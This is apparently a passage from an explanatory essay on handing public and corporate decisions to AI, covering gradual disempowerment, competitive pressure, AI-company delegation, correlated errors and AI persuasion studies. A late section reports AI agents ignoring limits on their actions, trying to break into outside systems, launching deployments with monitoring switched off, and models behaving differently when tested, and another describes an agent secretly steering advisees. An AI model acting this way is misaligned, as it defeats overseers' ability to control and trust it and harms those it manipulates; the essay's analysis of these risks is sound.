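Vaccaro and colleagues used this method on their own automated review. AI agents screened thousands of papers and extracted the results, while the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. A second AI system, from a different developer, also checked random samples and agreed with 90 per cent of the screening decisions. The researchers call their checks small and warn that different models may make similar errors. An audit also leaves mistakes outside the sample uncorrected until someone uses the findings to search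 for them.

People can also control the rules and objectives and leave individual decisions to the machine. If a benefits formula is too hard on people who have just left hospital, a legislature can change it for all of them, while a caseworker can help only those whose files they see. It is also fairer to hold elected politicians responsible for the results of a rule than for individual decisions, because they chose the rule and had time to consider it.

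Rule-makers cannot foresee every hardship, so they need to learn from appeals and audits. The officials behind Robodebt ignored the appeals they lost. A law could prevent that by requiring an agency to suspend a program once appeals had overturned a set share of its decisions. The agency could restart the program only after the legislature or a court had approved the corrected version.

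## What could a society lose by handing its decisions to machines?

When a tax office automates its assessments, an army its supply planning and a newspaper its reporting, all three become faster and cheaper. But the people who used to do this work also had some influence over how their institutions behaved, and that influence can disappear gradually over many handovers, each of which looked sensible at the time. Appeals and audits can show whether a program decides individual cases well, but they are less likely to reveal this loss.

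### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose control of their societies by handing decisions to machines, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. People influence institutions deliberately, by voting, complaining and choosing what to buy, but also because institutions need them. An employer has to offer terms that workers will accept, and a government has to keep enough citizens willing to pay taxes and obey the law. Kulveit and colleagues expect this second kind of influence to weaken as AI supplies the labour.

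Most households live on wages, and companies make what those households can afford. If a company has no employees, nobody can go on strike against it. If wages fall far enough as a share of income, supplying other automated companies may also become more profitable for companies than supplying people.

Culture has depended on people too, because people had to write the songs, teach the children and pass on the ideas. A belief that left its followers unable to work tended to die out with them or lose followers to other beliefs. AI weakens this check because it can produce and spread such a belief without being harmed by it.

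The state may be the most serious case. Governments have granted rights partly because they needed taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. If a few AI companies paid most of the tax and software did the clerks' jobs, a government could ignore its citizens with much less risk. Countries that live on oil revenue are a rough comparison, since many tax their citizens lightly and give them little say. Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, shows that this is not inevitable.

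Changes in each area can speed up the others. Companies that profit from automation can pay for lobbying and media that favour more of it, and a government that depends on those companies has less reason to resist.

### Would people really lose control?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online essay about the paper, accepts that wages may disappear but points out that people would still own the machines and governments could tax the profits. Suppose AI made an economy ten times larger, 90 per cent of the new income went to the owners of AI companies, and the government took half of that. It would collect about four times the country's present income, enough to make every citizen rich.

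Taxing AI would solve the problem of income, but people would depend more on the state to keep paying them just when it needed them less. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but someone who lives entirely on state payments has no such fallback.

The essay mainly concludes that power would probably become concentrated among a few owners and officials, rather than be lost by everyone. Its author guesses that total disempowerment by AI systems that do what their developers intend is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals. Only a few dozen people run the leading states and AI companies. They could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and agree among themselves to stop.

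Defenders of the original argument reply that people can keep formal power after losing real control. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has no say over taxes. Critics answer that English kings knew they were losing their powers, because they lost them through civil war and revolution. The example therefore supports the claim that a ruler can keep a title without the power, but not that this happens unnoticed.

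In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, raises the broader objection that such scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse, and show a society sliding towards disaster with no serious opposition. In practice, people form movements, and their opponents form others. Fear of advanced AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives, much as depositors can ruin a sound bank by believing it will fail.

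This is a good reason to doubt any forecast of a smooth decline. It is a weaker reason to delay a response, as the online essay suggests doing, because some forms of resistance lose their force over time, such as strikes, which work only while the employer needs the strikers.

A society can hand over decisions without losing control. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people may keep effective rights to decide, other systems to switch to, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. Disempowerment becomes permanent only if all realistic ways to regain control disappear. A city that hires a company to time its traffic signals can still regain control if it owns the data and can hire another company. If it has dismissed its engineers and no other company can run the signals, its legal right to cancel the contract is of little use.

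### Why competitors stop waiting for people

Keeping the ability to return decisions to people takes time and money, which competitors may not be willing to spend. Suppose a company takes a product from idea to sale in ten steps of ten days each, and AI can do any step in one day. Automating the first step cuts the total from 100 days to 91, making the company about 1.1 times as fast. Once nine steps are automated, the total is 19 days, ten of which are spent on the one step a person still does. Automating that step cuts the total to 10 days, making the company 1.9 times as fast as it was with nine steps automated.

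The general rule, known in computing as Amdahl's law, is:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ k)

Here p is the share of the process's original time taken up by the part a company automates, and k is how many times faster the machine does that part. As a company automates more of the process, each remaining human step limits the overall speed more. A company that keeps a person in the last step for good reasons may lose its customers to one that automates that step.

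Competitive pressure can change decisions before machines replace the people making them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, predicts that workers will first compete against teams that combine people and AI assistants. If those teams are more efficient but their output reflects human values less well, important work will come to reflect those values less, even though every team includes a person.

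In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) sees law as a key way to protect human participation from competitive pressure. Even a company that would prefer to keep its staff may have to replace them to survive, and rival armies face a similar problem. A law can change this by binding all competitors at once. If every bank must have a person decide whether to repossess a home, no bank loses business to a domestic rival by doing so. Such a law helps less against foreign competitors and least between armies, since no court can reliably enforce it on both sides. Caputo also recognises that protecting participation may mean accepting worse results, for example if AI became better than people at distributing welfare benefits.

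### What AI companies reserve for people

The companies that develop AI are an early test of whether people can keep making decisions under this pressure. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, describes how far these companies have delegated their own research to AI. At Anthropic, AI writes more than 90 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase. The share of research and development work that AI leads under human supervision rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic found that its Claude models were waiting for a person for about 80 per cent of session time.

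People still set the overall direction, and chief executives, safety committees and other senior staff make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model. But Pistillo and colleagues found it unclear which of these decisions the companies have committed to leave to people however capable AI becomes. Anthropic has said it is considering requiring human approval of "certain decisions", without saying which.

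Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. At that rate, people would take almost two years to review an incident that produced 5,000 flags needing human attention, though the company could presumably add reviewers in an emergency.

Reserving a decision for a person also achieves little if that person simply accepts what the machine proposes. In one trial, an AI agent had secret instructions to favour a particular option, and the people it advised chose that option 86 per cent of the time. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that companies mix deliberately flawed proposals with the real ones and count how many their decision-makers reject. American airports already test their staff similarly, by projecting images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens.

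### Orders that nobody refuses

A ruler who wants to arrest opponents or cancel an election has always needed other people to carry out the orders. In August 1991, hardliners tried to take power in Moscow, but members of an elite security unit refused to storm the parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Officials can also resist by resigning, leaking documents or working slowly. Automated police and offices would remove this check on rulers if they obeyed every order.

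Machines do not have to be obedient, and developers already train AI models to refuse some requests. A security robot that reliably refused unlawful orders might protect citizens better than soldiers, who have often obeyed such orders. But overcoming soldiers' refusal means persuading or replacing large numbers of them, while whoever controls the robots' software could remove the refusal from every robot with one update. The protection therefore depends on who can change the software, and whether a court or an opposition party can block the change.

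Refusal can also harm democracy, as when an official ignores a new government's lawful policy and frustrates the voters who chose it. A society that automated its offices would lose some of this obstruction, along with some of the protection that refusal gives against a would-be dictator. But it could automate some offices and not others. Software that controls weapons, makes arrests or counts votes could help a would-be dictator a great deal, while software that issues parking permits would be of little help.

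### One error everywhere

When many institutions rely on the same AI model, their mistakes are likely to coincide. Suppose three banks each wrongly refuse 10 per cent of sound loan applicants. If their errors are unrelated, all three will refuse only one sound applicant in 1,000. If they use the same model and data, 100 in 1,000 will have nowhere to borrow, even though each bank is as accurate as before.

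Variety also helps to expose errors. Researchers could see that something was wrong with asylum decisions in Miami because judges there decided similar cases so differently. If one model had refused nearly all of those applicants, its decisions would have looked consistent. A second AI system is a useful check only if it does not share the first one's weaknesses, and Pistillo and colleagues warn that AI monitors may have the same blind spots as the agents they monitor.

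A government could reduce the danger by using several independently developed systems and comparing their answers. It would then have to accept some unequal treatment, because two people in the same circumstances might get different decisions.

### When the machine persuades the voters

Citizens could keep the final say over their society's goals and still lose control of those goals if machines shaped what they wanted. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the main test, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages about it with a person or an AI system. The human persuaders could win up to £1,000. The debaters among them had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international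 competition, and had about eight hours of paid preparation on topics they had helped to choose.

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters coached with the AI that beat them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and started almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI's replies to the length and speed of human ones, it did no better than the coached debaters. In another experiment, which tested behaviour rather than opinions, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money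 to charity.

Among participants who initially opposed the policy, 48 per cent of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

Participants gave these ratings right after one conversation, and voters outside an experiment usually hear from more than one side. The results do not show what would happen if the same few models also wrote most of the news and advised most of the politicians.

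People can be persuaded and still make their own choices. A voter who changes her mind after learning accurate facts has arguably gained control over her decision. But she has lost some control if the chatbot's owner chose which facts she would hear and she would have decided differently had she known what was left out. This can happen even if she knows she is talking to a machine, so labelling chatbots is not enough. Voters also need access to rival sources and a way to find out what instructions the chatbot was given. Officials who oversee AI need the same safeguards, since a persuasive system could convince them not to correct it.

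### Can present systems be trusted with an objective?

A government that gave a machine an objective would need to know that the machine would keep pursuing it when nobody was checking. In 2026, AI agents from leading companies repeatedly ignored limits on their actions, and some tried to break into outside computer systems.

Developers do not yet know how to guarantee that a system will pursue the goals they intend, which researchers call the alignment problem. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has written that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree". Anthropic has acknowledged that there are "simple ways to disable monitoring", according to Pistillo and colleagues, who cite an October 2026 review of the company's risk report by METR, an independent evaluator. They also say that OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring switched off.

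A machine would need to be highly capable to run a country well, but if its goals were wrong, that capability could let it do more harm and would probably make it better at hiding those goals.

Better testing may not solve the problem soon. According to Pistillo and colleagues, models increasingly detect when they are being tested and behave differently. Standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from one researchers deliberately trained to have bad goals. Present systems are easier to trust with a narrow task whose results, such as crashes, people can measure independently than with a broad objective like the welfare of a population.

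### The cost of keeping machines out

Refusing to delegate decisions to machines also harms people, though the harm is easy to overlook because it is familiar. At the crash rates in the insurers' study of robotaxis, human drivers would have about 1,200 more injury crashes than Waymo's cars over every billion miles. If the New York bail study is even roughly right, keeping the judges' methods meant jailing thousands of people unnecessarily.

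Delay and corruption also continue when officials keep making the decisions. A refugee may wait years for an official to read a file that software could summarise in minutes. Officials who choose contractors in private can take bribes, and a program that applies a published formula would leave less room for this. Putting a person in charge of a machine that already does better often lowers accuracy, so even this cautious compromise can harm people.

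*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* takes this argument furthest. The paper argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, so if AI were reliably on their side, it could be "a grave mistake" not to hand over control. Better decisions might also give people more control over what happens to them. But nobody can yet establish that AI would be reliably on people's side when pursuing broad political objectives.

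The case for handing decisions to machines is much stronger for narrow tasks where the machines have a good record and a mistaken handover can be reversed. For example, a city can license robotaxis for a year at a time, which provides most of the safety benefit and still lets the city reverse its decision. Banning them would lead to more injuries and do almost nothing to protect people from a government whose automated police cannot refuse an order.
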